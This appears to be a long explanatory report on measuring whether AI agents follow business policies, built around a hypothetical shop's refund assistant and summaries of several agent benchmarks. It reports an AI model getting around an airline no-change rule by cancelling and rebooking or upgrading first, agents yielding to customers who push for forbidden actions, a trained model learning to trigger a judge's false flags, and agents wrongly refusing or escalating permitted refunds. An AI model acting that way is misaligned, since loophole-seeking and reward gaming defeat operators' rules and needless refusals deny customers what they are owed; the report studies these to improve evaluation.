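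Code can produce more cases by changing the values. *Governance at the Boundary* (Li and Wang, 2026) turned five bank scenarios into 100 variants by changing the people, countries, amounts and ownership shares. For example, lowering a holding company's stake from 26% to 24% reverses the correct action. If the shop's generator calculates the expected result from the limit, raising the limit to $150 will update every affected case.

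### Four types of rule

Li and Wang's benchmark, Fiducia-bench, tests agents on the background checks that banks run on customers. Its policy is a file of ten rules, each with an identifier, a severity, a wording for people and a check for code. The checks come in four types, which also fit the shop's rules:

| Type of rule | Name in Fiducia-bench | Example for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Required earlier step | require_before | A successful identity check comes before any refund |
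| Allow-list | allow_list | The refund is for one of the identified customer's own orders |
| State condition | state_assert | The purchase is no more than 30 days old |
| Conditional prohibition | forbid_when | No refund if it would take the order's total above $100 |

Some rules fit more than one type, and the choice matters when a fact is missing. The shop could require that goods be unopened for a refund, or forbid refunds on opened goods. If nobody recorded the condition of the box, a refund fails the requirement but passes the prohibition. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns a written policy into rules that block forbidden tool calls. For this reason, the system defaults to requirements when a rule concerns confirmation or authorization. It also takes facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, never from the agent's claims. The shop's test should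 likewise ignore the agent's statement "I've verified your identity" unless the identity tool returned a success.

These four types check calls that the assistant made. A missing handover leaves no call to check, so it needs a separate test at the end of the run. In Fiducia-bench, each task lists the facts that require the agent to act or forbid it from acting. A run succeeds only if the agent completes the task, breaks no critical rule and escalates the case exactly when it should.

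### Checking each call against the records at that moment

A rule about the state of an order has to use the state at the time of the call. Suppose a customer returns two $80 items from one order, and the assistant issues two refunds:

| Call | Refunded before the call | Refunded after the call | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $80 | $0 | $80 | Permitted |
| Second $80 | $80 | $160 | Violation |

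The final total of $160 shows that a call broke the limit, but not which one. Final records can also make a valid refund look like a violation. If the shop forbids refunds on items it has already refunded, every valid refund appears to break that rule once it is recorded. Final records can also hide violations, such as an identity check that came too late.

Fiducia-bench therefore replays each trace. It loads a fresh copy of the starting records, repeats the agent's calls in order, and checks the rules against the records as they stood at each call. This works only if the tools return the same results every time. The shop must also keep the date fixed, or a purchase that was 30 days old in the original run will be 31 days old when the test runs again the next day.

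The trace alone isn't enough either. If the assistant refunded the first $80 yesterday in another conversation, today's trace contains a single $80 refund that looks fine. Only the starting records show that the order had only $20 left to refund.

### What happens when several components share the work

Li and Wang built the benchmark to test whether splitting an agent into components makes it worse at following policy. They ran 626 episodes, nearly all in a grid of 100 task variants, two models and three designs: a single agent, a three-stage pipeline, and a coordinator that delegates to specialised subagents. Each pipeline stage receives only the previous stage's summary, and the coordinator receives only its subagents' reports.

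The main result concerns facts that one component discovered and another needed. The table shows how often such a fact was missing from every summary along the way, in tasks where it had to cross two boundaries:

| Model | Single agent | Pipeline | Coordinator and subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 (0%) | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 of 27 (0%) | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

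Facts missing from the subagents' reports led to both missed checks and unnecessary escalations. In one scenario, the reports left out a hidden owner of the business, so nobody screened that person. In another, a customer shared a name with a public official but had a different birth date and nationality. When the reports omitted those differences, the coordinator escalated a harmless case.

The single agent's rate is 0% by definition, because it has no boundary at which to lose a fact. The result for Qwen is large enough to take seriously, but GPT-4.1 mini's one lost fact in 18 or 30 could easily be chance, so the study doesn't show that the problem persists in that model. Both models are also old and did very badly overall. Only 8 of the 596 runs in the main grid met the full standard for success, and many ran out of steps. A script played the customers and responded to particular phrases,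 so an agent could fail because of how it worded a question.

Even so, the shop has this kind of boundary whenever its assistant passes a customer to a human. The returns specialist has already seen a colleague repeat five questions after a handover. A test could check that the handover note includes the identity check result, the order's earlier refunds and the condition of the goods.

### Five runs and three measures

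Suppose the shop tests five requests. Three are valid refunds that the assistant should issue itself: one for $80, one for $35 and one for $60. The other two are a $120 claim and a claim for two $80 items on one order, both of which should go to a human. The shop then calculates three rates:

violation rate = runs with at least one violation / all runs

wrongful-refusal rate = permitted refunds that the assistant withheld / all permitted refunds requested

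completion without violation = runs with the right outcome and no violation / all runs

Withholding a refund includes passing the customer to a human for no reason. Withholding counts separately from violations because the policy allows the assistant to issue these refunds but doesn't require it to. The table also shows whether the customer got the money and whether the final records are right, two ordinary measures of completion.

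| Run | Customer got the money | Final records right | Violation | Wrongful refusal | Completed without violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 refund after an identity check | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| $120 refund | Yes | No | Yes | Not applicable | No |
| Two $80 refunds on one order | Yes | No | Yes | Not applicable | No |
| $35 refund, then the identity check | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
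| Refusal of a valid $60 refund | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Rate** | **80%** | **40%** | **60%** | **33%** | **20%** |

The violation rate doesn't count the refused $60 refund, and the wrongful-refusal rate doesn't count any of the three violations. Completion without violation counts all four bad runs as failures, but it gives a wrongly refused refund the same weight as a payment to an unidentified customer.

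It can also reward an assistant that does nothing useful. On these five requests, an assistant that passed every customer to a human would have no violations and score 40% for completion without violation, twice the score of the assistant in the table, but its wrongful-refusal rate of 100% would reveal the problem. The shop therefore needs all three figures, just as CRM-Agent-Bench needed results for whole contracts as well as for prohibitions.

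A check that looks at each refund separately would miss the two $80 refunds. Anthropic gives a sample grader for a refund task that requires an identity check and a refund of no more than $100. That would suit a policy that limits each refund, but this shop limits each order. For every refund, its check has to be:

earlier refunds on the order + this refund ≤ $100

All these rates depend on the mix of cases. If the shop added 20 easy refunds that the assistant handled correctly, the violation rate would fall from 60% to 12% even though the assistant hadn't changed. A rate for each rule is more stable. In the table, the assistant broke the $100 limit in both runs that tested it, and the identity rule in one of the four runs with a refund.

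Some researchers calculate the violation rate per tool call instead of per run. Yu and colleagues tested an agent on τ²-bench's airline tasks and found that 234 of its 353 record-changing calls (66%) broke the policy. With their blocking rules in place, 3 of 116 did (3%). The agent made about as many permitted calls as before (113, compared with 119), so the rules seem to have removed mostly forbidden calls without making the agent too cautious.

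### Completion under policy in ST-WebAgentBench

Completion without violation already has a name in research on agents that use websites. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, call it completion under policy, or CuP. For each task, C is 1 if the agent finished and 0 if it didn't, V is the number of violations, and:

CuP = share of tasks with C = 1 and V = 0

The benchmark has grown since its first edition. A conference listing for *ST-WebAgentBench* gives 222 tasks, while the current version has 375, with 3,057 policies attached to them. The tasks take place in three business applications: a code-hosting site, an online shop's back office and a customer database. The researchers tested three public agents, all running on the older model GPT-4o:

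| Agent | Plain completion | Completion under policy |
|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | About 34% | 20% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% |
| **Average** | **24.3%** | **15.0%** |

On average, about 38% of completed tasks involved at least one violation. WebVoyager has the smallest gap between the two scores, but the researchers attribute this to how seldom it reached the pages where policies applied. A small gap therefore doesn't necessarily show that an agent follows policies well.

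This scoring is also lenient, because a task counts if any of three attempts succeeds. When all three attempts had to succeed and comply, the agents scored between 2% and 5%.

Completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one policy to 7.1% on those with five or more, while plain completion hardly changed. Some decline is inevitable, because an agent that obeyed each rule 95% of the time, independently, would obey all five rules 77% of the time and all ten rules 60% of the time. Scores from companies with different numbers of rules therefore aren't comparable.

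Much of each test can be reused for new tasks. Levy and colleagues wrote templates for common rules, such as asking before an irreversible action or staying out of certain pages, and the evaluator fills in the forbidden addresses or the required wording for each task. The consent check uses string similarity to compare the agent's message with a preset text, so it may reject a clear request that is worded differently.

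### Violations that neither the records nor the reply reveals

Some policy violations don't show up in the final records or the reply. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports one in SkyAssist, a simulated flight-booking service with eight tools and 20 policies. A customer asked for a flight to an airport with the code LLW but didn't name a starting point. The agent correctly asked for one but also ran a search without it, which the policy forbids. A search changes no records and the reply was right, so only the trace shows the violation. Booking a flight before the customer confirms the price can be just as hard to detect, because the booking may be exactly what the customer wanted.

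PROBE trains a small model to play customers who draw out such violations. The model sees only the conversation. It earns a reward each time the agent breaks a policy, with half the credit for the second violation of the same policy and none after that, so it has a reason to look for new ones. The table shows how many of the 20 policies the agent broke at least once in 50 conversations, as judged by code:

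| Who played the customer | Policies broken |
|---|---|
| Fixed scripts | 1 |
| Untrained model with 30 billion parameters | 7 |
| PROBE's trained model with 4 billion parameters | 11 |
| Fixed scripts written to trigger each policy | 11 |
| Model with 30 billion parameters that simply tried to book its trip | 12 |

Mishra and colleagues emphasise the gain from training, but the last two rows are more useful to the shop. Scripts written from the rules found as many broken policies as the trained model, though with fewer violations in total. This supports writing cases for each limit. A cooperative simulated customer did as well as either, because it got far enough to reach the booking rules. (The researchers treat a difference of one policy as a tie.)

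If an agent didn't break a policy, the runs may not have tested it. In one evaluation, the agent ran 461 searches but made only three bookings and no cancellations. In one conversation, a customer repeatedly asked to book for eight people, but the agent never called the booking tool, so the passenger limit wasn't tested. The shop should report how many runs reached the refund tool and treat zero violations in zero attempts as missing data. It can test late-stage rules sooner by starting some cases with an order that already has an $80 refund.

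PROBE also shows the risk of using a judge where code would do. During training, a language model judged four of the policies. Two of the researchers then labelled 208 examples and agreed on all but one. The judge matched them on only 39.6%, because it reported violations in 77% of the examples, compared with their 20%. One rule requires the customer to confirm before the agent changes anything, and every violation of it that the judge reported in this sample was false. One version of the trained model learned to produce conversations that the judge would flag, even though code confirmed none of them as violations of that rule.

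Such errors matter for larger claims about hidden violations. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used GPT-5 to judge successful runs on τ-bench and concluded that 27% to 78% of them hid a violation, depending on the model and domain. Their count includes false statements about policy and unanswered questions as well as forbidden actions, so it doesn't measure how often agents gave unauthorised refunds. After they excluded the runs with violations, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeded in all four attempts fell to between 2% and 24%. The finding that successful runs can hide violations is credible, since code-based checks in other studies also find them, but the exact figures depend on the judge.

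### Rules drafted by a language model

A long policy can produce many checks. Sharma and colleagues took one airline agent's instructions and extracted 68 rules about replies and 36 about the order of steps. A language model can draft checks from a policy like this, but some will be wrong.

Yu and colleagues found structural faults in 29 of the 79 draft rules (37%) in their airline test and 7 of the 53 (13%) in retail. One retail draft turned "authenticate the user first" into a ban on every tool until the customer had authenticated, including the tools that perform the authentication. An airline draft required the customer's approval for lookups, so the agent couldn't have checked a flight's status without asking. Their system uses the rules to block calls, but if the rules were used as tests, the same faults would cause good runs to be marked as violations.

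Code can find many such faults by comparing the rule with the list of tools, but others appear only in use. A telecom policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, and the model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. When the researchers tested the rule on old runs that had passed the benchmark, it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same ban refused none of the 44 valid calls to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, so only its use with payment requests needed fixing.

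The shop can do the same with runs that its returns specialist has approved. A rule that flags most of them is probably wrong. The shop can also find rules that are too lenient by testing them on known violations, such as the two $80 refunds.

### Policies with more than one reading

Even a correct translation into code can't settle what an unclear policy means. The figure of 66% for forbidden airline calls is based on requiring the customer to confirm each change separately. If one confirmation can cover a batch of changes, the same agent behaviour gives a figure of 36.8%.

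The τ²-bench flight task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed through a loophole belongs to a group of similar cases. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, and the test expected the agent to refuse them. In the model's system card, Anthropic describes two ways in which Opus 4.5 got around the rule:

- It cancelled the booking and made a new one, on the reasoning that this wasn't a change.
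- It upgraded the customer to a higher cabin, which the policy allowed, and then changed the flight, which the policy allowed for that cabin.

The system card describes this more cautiously than Anthropic's guide to evaluations does, as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. What counts as a pass still depends on the airline. In the earlier τ-bench task about a flight to San Francisco, the expected solution was to cancel and rebook.

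Anthropic wrote a corrected version of the airline tasks, which dealt with the loopholes and several other faults:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 looked equally good on the original tasks. After the tasks were corrected, their scores differed by ten points, although loopholes account for only part of the change. Anthropic advises against using the original airline section to measure how well models follow policy. It also found that the behaviour disappeared when the policy stated that it aimed to prevent flight changes by any route.

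The shop's policy has a similar gap. The assistant might respond to a $180 claim by refunding $100 and passing the remaining $80 to a human. No refund exceeds the limit, but the shop may have wanted a person to inspect any expensive item before it refunded anything. If so, the policy should require the assistant to pass the whole claim to a human, and the test should fail if the assistant refunds any of it.

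The shop can find these gaps by applying Anthropic's standard for a good task, which is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The returns specialist and a colleague could each mark the cases near the limits without seeing the other's answers. Where they disagree, the shop should change the policy before it scores the assistant. Until then, it can leave those cases out or report the rate under both readings.

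### When the expected answer breaks the policy

Test writers can also get the policy wrong. The audit *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, August 2026) used language models to check whether the behaviour that a benchmark expects obeys the benchmark's own policy. For the 50 airline tasks in τ³-bench, one judge's scores averaged 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the other's averaged 3.80.

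These scores don't show that half the answers are wrong. Most τ³-bench annotations state only the final outcome, such as whether the airline should approve a cancellation, and the judges took off points for every required step that an annotation left out. The judges also agreed only moderately with the one person who rated 50 generated tasks, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.67 across the measures. A low score is therefore a reason to review a task but isn't enough to justify deleting it.

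The researchers' examples of generated tasks are more persuasive. When they examined low-scoring tasks, they found five recurring faults in the expected behaviour: invented steps, missing questions, missing confirmations, wrong compensation and forbidden actions. In one task, the expected behaviour included offering insurance after booking, which the policy forbids, and changing a passenger's details without asking for confirmation, so an agent that followed the policy would have failed. If a model writes the shop's expected results, the returns specialist should check each one against the policy before using it.

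The audit also measured how much of the policy the tasks tested, counting an item as covered if at least three tasks had a customer ask for something it rules out. The τ³-bench airline tasks covered 31% of the items according to one judge and 46% according to the other. An agent could pass many of these tasks without refusing a forbidden request. The shop's policy is short enough to count coverage by hand, and every rule that lacks a test case just outside its limit still needs one.

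## What a public benchmark score says about an agent under local restrictions

No public benchmark includes the shop's refund rules, because they are specific to one agent. Coding work varies less between companies. Suppose the shop wants a coding agent to maintain its website and finds one that solves 80% of the tasks in a public benchmark. In the benchmark, the agent could install any software and download from any site. At the shop, it will have an ordinary user account and be able to download only from sites the IT department has approved. The published score helps the shop only if it predicts, at least roughly, how well the agent will work under those restrictions.

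### Twelve agents at three levels of restriction

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, tested this directly. They built Boundary-Bench, a tool that adds security restrictions to an existing benchmark, and applied it to the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They ran twelve pairs of model and harness three times on every task at each of three levels:

| Level | Network | Files | Privileges |
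|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Open | Writable | Administrator |
| Non-root | Open | Whatever an ordinary user may change | Ordinary user |
| Strictest | 205 approved domains | Read-only outside a small workspace | Ordinary user who can't gain more rights |

The operating system enforced the limits, and nobody told the agents about them. An agent discovered a limit only when a download or installation failed with an ordinary error message. The study therefore measures how well agents work within limits rather than whether they obey rules. A blocked attempt is not a violation here, unlike a forbidden refund attempt by an assistant that has read the policy.

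At the strictest level, every pair succeeded less often and cost more. Losses ranged from 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and cost increases from 16.0% to 167.3%. The table shows six of the twelve pairs:

| Model (harness) | Success at control | Success at strictest level | Loss in points | Cost increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 83.9% | 74.2% | 9.7 | 29% |
| Grok 4.5 (Grok Build) | 82.0% | 74.9% | 7.1 | 167% |
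| GPT-5.6 Terra (Codex) | 79.0% | 63.3% | 15.7 | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Claude Code) | 79.0% | 67.8% | 11.2 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Claude Code) | 73.4% | 55.1% | 18.3 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (Codex) | 71.9% | 53.9% | 18.0 | 16% |

Unrestricted scores can predict how the twelve pairs rank under an enforced policy, but not how much performance each pair loses. In Davidovich and colleagues' figures, the rank correlation between success at control and success at the strictest level is about 0.97. Their conclusion that unrestricted scores can't predict performance under an enforced policy is therefore too strong where ranking is concerned.

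The study gives no confidence intervals for the losses. Grok's and Sonnet's losses differ by 11 points, several times the variation between repeated runs, so the difference is probably real. Terra lost 15.7 points and Qwen3.7 Max lost 16.5, but that order could easily reverse in another three runs.

### Tasks that the restrictions made impossible

Seven of the 89 tasks had no solution at the strictest level. Six require the agent to write to a read-only location, such as the system folder for installed programs. The seventh needs a file from Hugging Face, a model and data sharing site that isn't on the approved list. Without these seven tasks, the losses range from 2.4 to 13.5 points.

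The impossible tasks also account for most of Grok's extra cost. One pass through all 89 tasks cost $46 in the control condition and $123 at the strictest level, an increase of 167%. For the 82 solvable tasks alone, the cost rose 68%, from $45 to $76. The seven impossible tasks went from just over $1 to about $48. A spending limit per task would cap this waste. Telling the agent which folders and sites are off limits might prevent some of it, but the study didn't test that.

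The researchers also found a way to predict where agents' success rates would fall. Terminal-Bench supplies a reference solution for each task, and they ran these solutions at the strictest level before looking at any agent's results. Fifty still worked. For another 32 tasks, the supplied solution failed and the researchers wrote one that complied. The agents' average success rate barely changed on the 50 tasks, from 73.8% to 71.8%, but fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32. A company whose test tasks come with known solutions can make the same check without paying for any agent runs.

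Agents rarely gave up when they hit a restriction. On the 82 solvable tasks, the share of runs that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, while the share that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. Restrictions can also add effort that the success rate doesn't show. In 100 runs of one task at each level, Luna's success rate stayed at about 84%, but its median cost nearly tripled, mostly because it built replacements for software it couldn't install.

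### The same model in another harness

Davidovich and colleagues also ran two of the models in each other's harness. Codex is OpenAI's harness, and Grok Build is xAI's.

| Model | Codex, control | Grok Build, control | Codex, strictest | Grok Build, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 34.5% | 53.9% | 25.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 76.8% | 82.0% | 62.9% | 74.9% |

Without restrictions, Grok led Luna by 5 points in Codex and by 47 in Grok Build. A score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and so does the ability to cope with restrictions. Under restrictions, Grok lost 7 points in Grok Build, its own harness, and 14 in Codex. Luna lost about a quarter of its successes in both harnesses, although that came to only 9 points in Grok Build, compared with 18 in Codex.

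Changing the harness changes the prompts, tools and interface at once, so we can't tell from the experiment why Luna did so badly. The experiment also covers only two models. But other benchmarks show harness effects too. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study of six benchmarks, found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark.

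A benchmark score reported under one model's name can include another model's answers. When safety filters flag a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic has Claude Opus 4.8 answer it by default. In Boundary-Bench, Opus answered 29.9% of the requests in runs labelled Fable 5.

An agent's score also depends on the computing resources and files it is given. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found a six-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and least computing resources. *WorkWorlds* (2026) ran the same eight office tasks in a simulated company built before the tasks existed, and again with materials that experts had selected for each task. The pass rate was 68.0% in the simulated company and 76.7% with the selected materials, because agents found the evidence more often in the selected materials. Eight tasks is a small sample, but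 agents will probably have similar trouble in a company with cluttered folders.

### Graders that fail in a new environment

One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to build the database program SQLite and make it available as a command. At the strictest level, all 36 runs failed. Many agents had built the program correctly in the folder the task named, but the check looked for it only where an administrator would install it. After the researchers changed the check to accept either place, 80.6% of the runs passed.

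The original check was reliable without restrictions, where it passed 97.2% of runs, but the restrictions made it reject good work. As a result, the score on this task appeared to fall by 97 points, when the real loss was about 17.

Davidovich and colleagues repaired five checks in this way, but scores rose on only two tasks. Across the benchmark, the repairs would raise the average success rate at the strictest level by about one point. In one of the other three tasks, the agents calculated the right averages but still scored 0% because they installed the statistical software where other programs couldn't find it.

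Anthropic advises that when a strong model never solves a task in many attempts, the task is usually broken. Under local restrictions, a score of 0% can also mean that the task is impossible or that every agent made the same mistake. A team has to read some traces and try a known solution to find out which.

Graders can also be too lenient. The task that needs the blocked Hugging Face file requires the agent to report the number of tokens in a dataset. In 13 runs at the strictest level, the agent submitted the expected number and passed, although it couldn't have downloaded the data. The models may have memorised the answer, but the traces aren't enough to prove it.

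A harness and a faulty grader can distort the same score. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after both the harness and the grading changed. The leaderboard's page for the harness *Claude Code* lists the model at 78%, which suggests the new harness added about 36 points and regrading by hand added the other 17. This split depends on the order in which the changes are counted, because fairer grading would probably have raised the score in the old harness too. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* says the leaderboard's researchers spent three days validating the result before they accepted it.

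### What the traces showed on τ-bench

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that nobody should trust a benchmark score without examining the traces behind it. They examined traces from 13 agents on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. They started with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones, and used these to write instructions for two language models, which judged from the traces whether each failure was the agent's fault. People then checked every task.

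They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy; in eight, the customer's instructions were ambiguous; and in eight, the database or the grading was wrong. Without these tasks, the agents' average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The score would have nearly doubled whether the excluded tasks were faulty or merely hard, because they made up half the benchmark and agents almost always failed them (the two averages imply a pass^5 of only 1.6%). Most of the faults are probably real, since an earlier audit by Amazon researchers had flagged 20 of the same 25 tasks. The human check was also necessary, because the two judges flagged 35 and 33 tasks, more than the 25 excluded.

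The traces also revealed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but a judge found that GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. Both models are old, but the shop would want this comparison for any assistant that can issue refunds.

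### Testing models inside a small version of the application

Another approach is to test each model in a small working copy of the product. Grynets and colleagues, who work at the software company EPAM, built three such reference applications: an agent that translates database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, a chatbot that answers from documentation, and the office agent described earlier. Each comes with its own data, evaluator and measures. Their method has eight steps:

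1. Define the application and what to measure.
2. Connect it to the shared test system.
3. Fix the plan of runs in advance.
4. Run the models.
5. Look for faults in the test before blaming the model.
6. Compare only results from the same conditions.
7. Choose a model that meets the requirements at an acceptable cost.
8. Publish the results and watch for changes.

The result is a profile of each model, with gaps for anything nobody has measured.

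In the fifth step, the researchers score an agent that does nothing. In the translation project, an empty translation beat the real agent on every headline measure they had published by then. One reason was that the original code often printed nothing, so an empty program matched its output perfectly.

They later ran 216 pieces of translated code against a real Oracle database. The agent had accepted 114 of its own translations, and 108 of the 216 proved correct. These totals are close only because two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. Of the 114 accepted translations, 25 were wrong or impossible to verify, while 19 that the agent had marked as failures were correct because they raised the same error as the original code.

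A test built for one application can still mislead if it is too small. For the chatbot, the researchers compared nine models and ran three finalists 15 times each on five scenarios. All three passed every run. They chose GPT-5.6 Terra, but it passed only five of their full set of ten scenarios. In four of the failures, the chatbot had not made a required search. Using a different model to choose the tools fixed two of those four.

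Grynets and colleagues also found that switching the model affected the office agent more than switching its harness. The average number of changes the agent made per run ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 across six models and from 0.4 to 0.7 across four harnesses. This seems to conflict with Luna's result, but Grynets and colleagues ran each combination only once and didn't check whether the changes were right. One of the models that made the most changes created 13 pages that nobody had asked for. Neither study therefore shows whether the model or the harness matters more in general.

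### Prompt improvements that help one task and hurt another

The prompt is part of the tested system too, and advice about prompts transfers poorly. Commey tested five prompts with two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model had 30 cases of three kinds: extracting data in the structured format JSON, answering from documents with citations, and following instructions about format. The table shows how many of the 30 cases passed every check with three of the prompts:

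| Model and task | Original prompt | Generic rules added | Full "improved" system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Qwen, document answers | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Qwen, instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Llama, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| Llama, document answers | 19 | 22 | 16 |
| Llama, instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 |

The same generic rules raised Qwen's results on extraction from 4 to 22 but lowered its results on document answers from 26 to 9. Commey also wrote a prompt meant to avoid conflict with the tasks' own rules, but results on document answers still fell to 21 for Qwen and 16 for Llama.

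Qwen's drop from 26 to 9 is too large to be chance, as the 95% confidence intervals (70% to 95%, and 17% to 48%) don't overlap. Smaller changes, such as Llama's drop from 19 to 16, could be chance. The document test checked only for a citation mark and certain expected words, so it didn't measure faithfulness. The gains on extraction partly reflect a very basic original prompt, which often produced extra text around the JSON. Commey wrote all the prompts and tests and ran each case once.

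The prompt rewrite that Grynets and colleagues tried on three deployments is weaker evidence of harm than it first appears, because the 3.4-point drop doesn't count as a result under their own rule for separating effects from noise. Still, Qwen's collapse is reason enough for the shop to rerun all its tests after any prompt change, including tests for functions the change wasn't meant to affect.

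### What public scores remain good for

Public scores are still useful for narrowing a long list of candidates. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points, but the rankings of 19 agents before and after the fixes had a rank correlation of 0.958. Rankings in Boundary-Bench were similarly stable when restrictions tightened. In both cases, an agent's original score was a poor estimate of its success rate after the tasks or restrictions changed, but a fairly good guide to whether it was strong or weak relative to the others.

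This works best when the gaps are large and the published score comes from the harness the company will use. Under the restrictions, GPT-5.6 Sol stayed ahead of Qwen3.7 Max, which it had led by 27 points at control, but not of Grok, which it had led by two. The scores must also come from the same version of the benchmark. Terminal-Bench has since reached version 4.0, which changes the time and memory limits, fixes tasks and removes those that had become too easy.

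The tasks can be more useful to a company than the published scores. Boundary-Bench is open source, so the company could rerun a few leading agents on Terminal-Bench with its own approved sites and folder permissions, then try the best two or three on real jobs from its website's backlog.

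## How much per-system evaluation each kind of application needs

A company can rerun Terminal-Bench under its own restrictions because other people have already written the tasks and their tests. The shop had no existing tasks or tests for refunds, so it had to write the cases and the expected results itself. Most applications fall between these two.

### What seven kinds of application can borrow

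The table shows what a team can reuse unchanged, what it has to adapt and what it has to write. Its entries are judgements based mainly on guidance from Anthropic, hamel.dev and Commey, not measurements of effort.

| Application | Borrow | Adapt | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction and classification | Accuracy, format checks | Lists of fields or categories | Labelled examples |
| Summarisation | Definition of faithfulness, side-by-side comparison | Judge's prompt, length limits | What counts as an important point |
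| RAG question answering | Faithfulness, recall@k | Judge, treatment of "I don't know" | Questions paired with passages, questions the documents don't answer |
| Research agents | Checks for support, coverage and source quality | List of trusted sources | Key facts for each report, expert verdicts |
| Coding agents | Public tasks, graders that run tests, pass@k | Harness, permissions, network access | Tasks from the company's own code |
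| Support agents with tools | Simulated customer, record comparison, pass^k | Customers' goals, simulated tools | Policy tests, starting records, expected outcomes |
| Computer-use agents | Checks of pages, files and databases | A safe copy of the company's programs | Tasks, expected outcomes, forbidden pages and buttons |

Extraction needs the least new evaluation work. When the shop pulls order numbers out of customers' emails, each email has one right answer that code can compare with the output. The shop only has to supply the labelled emails.

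Faithfulness can be defined the same way for every summariser, because no summary should add facts to its source. Each system still needs its own definition of what matters, since a finance director and an engineer want different points from the same incident report. Commey describes a hypothetical news-briefing service in which professional editors write reference summaries and choose the better of two candidates.

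The formulas for scoring search transfer between RAG systems, but each system needs its own test questions. Some should be questions the documents can't answer, to test whether the system says so. hamel.dev suggests starting with roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

Research agents search many sources and write a report. Anthropic recommends checking that the sources support each claim, that the report covers the key facts, and that the sources are authoritative. All three checks apply to any research agent, but a market overview and a scientific report need different key facts and sources. Experts may also disagree about whether a report is complete, and the right answer can change when the sources change.

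A computer-use agent works through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would. Two public benchmarks provide useful ways to grade one. WebArena checks the website's database to confirm that an order exists, rather than relying on the confirmation page, and OSWorld checks files, settings and databases after each task. But the agent can press any button a person could, so the company can learn almost nothing about what it might do from a list of its tools ("click", "type"). The company has to list the pages and buttons the agent must not use instead.

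### What makes the work grow

How much per-system evaluation an application needs depends mostly on four things: how many of its actions change something, how many conditions apply to each action, how much people disagree about quality, and how serious an error would be.

Testing the six limits on the shop's refund action took seven cases. If the shop added exchanges, cancellations and address changes, each with six limits, it would need at least 28 cases. It would need more to cover combinations, such as a customer who cancels an order after a refund.

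The tests a system needs can also depend on the user's role. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that a company's agent must respect the access rights of whoever it acts for. If an HR manager may see salaries but a salesperson may not, the same request needs a separate test for each role.

A team can also reduce evaluation work by limiting the actions its system can take. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 agents for *Measuring Agents in Production*, and six of those teams gave their agents read-only access. One such agent diagnoses outages and proposes a plan, which an engineer carries out. The shop could have its assistant propose refunds for the returns specialist to approve. A bad proposal would then waste a minute of the specialist's time instead of $180, although a specialist who approves 200 refunds a day may stop reading them closely.

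Evaluation takes more work when people can disagree about whether an output is good, because code can't check that. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of the 31 people who answered a question about evaluation methods used human review, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used rules. The researchers suggest that human review is common because tasks such as customer support and compliance need expert judgement. The sample is small, and LLM judges have improved since 2025, but even with better judges, someone would still have to decide what counts as good.

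Teams need more evidence when errors do more harm. If the shop sees no violations in n independent runs, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. The shop needs about 300 clean runs to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Even 300 runs may be too many for checking email labels, but 3,000 might be justified if an error could send a refund to the wrong person.

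Testing is even harder when errors take a long time to appear. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed automates insurance claims and learns of mistakes only through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. It was one of two teams that needed months to collect and label test data.

### Why general coding agents can rely more on public tests

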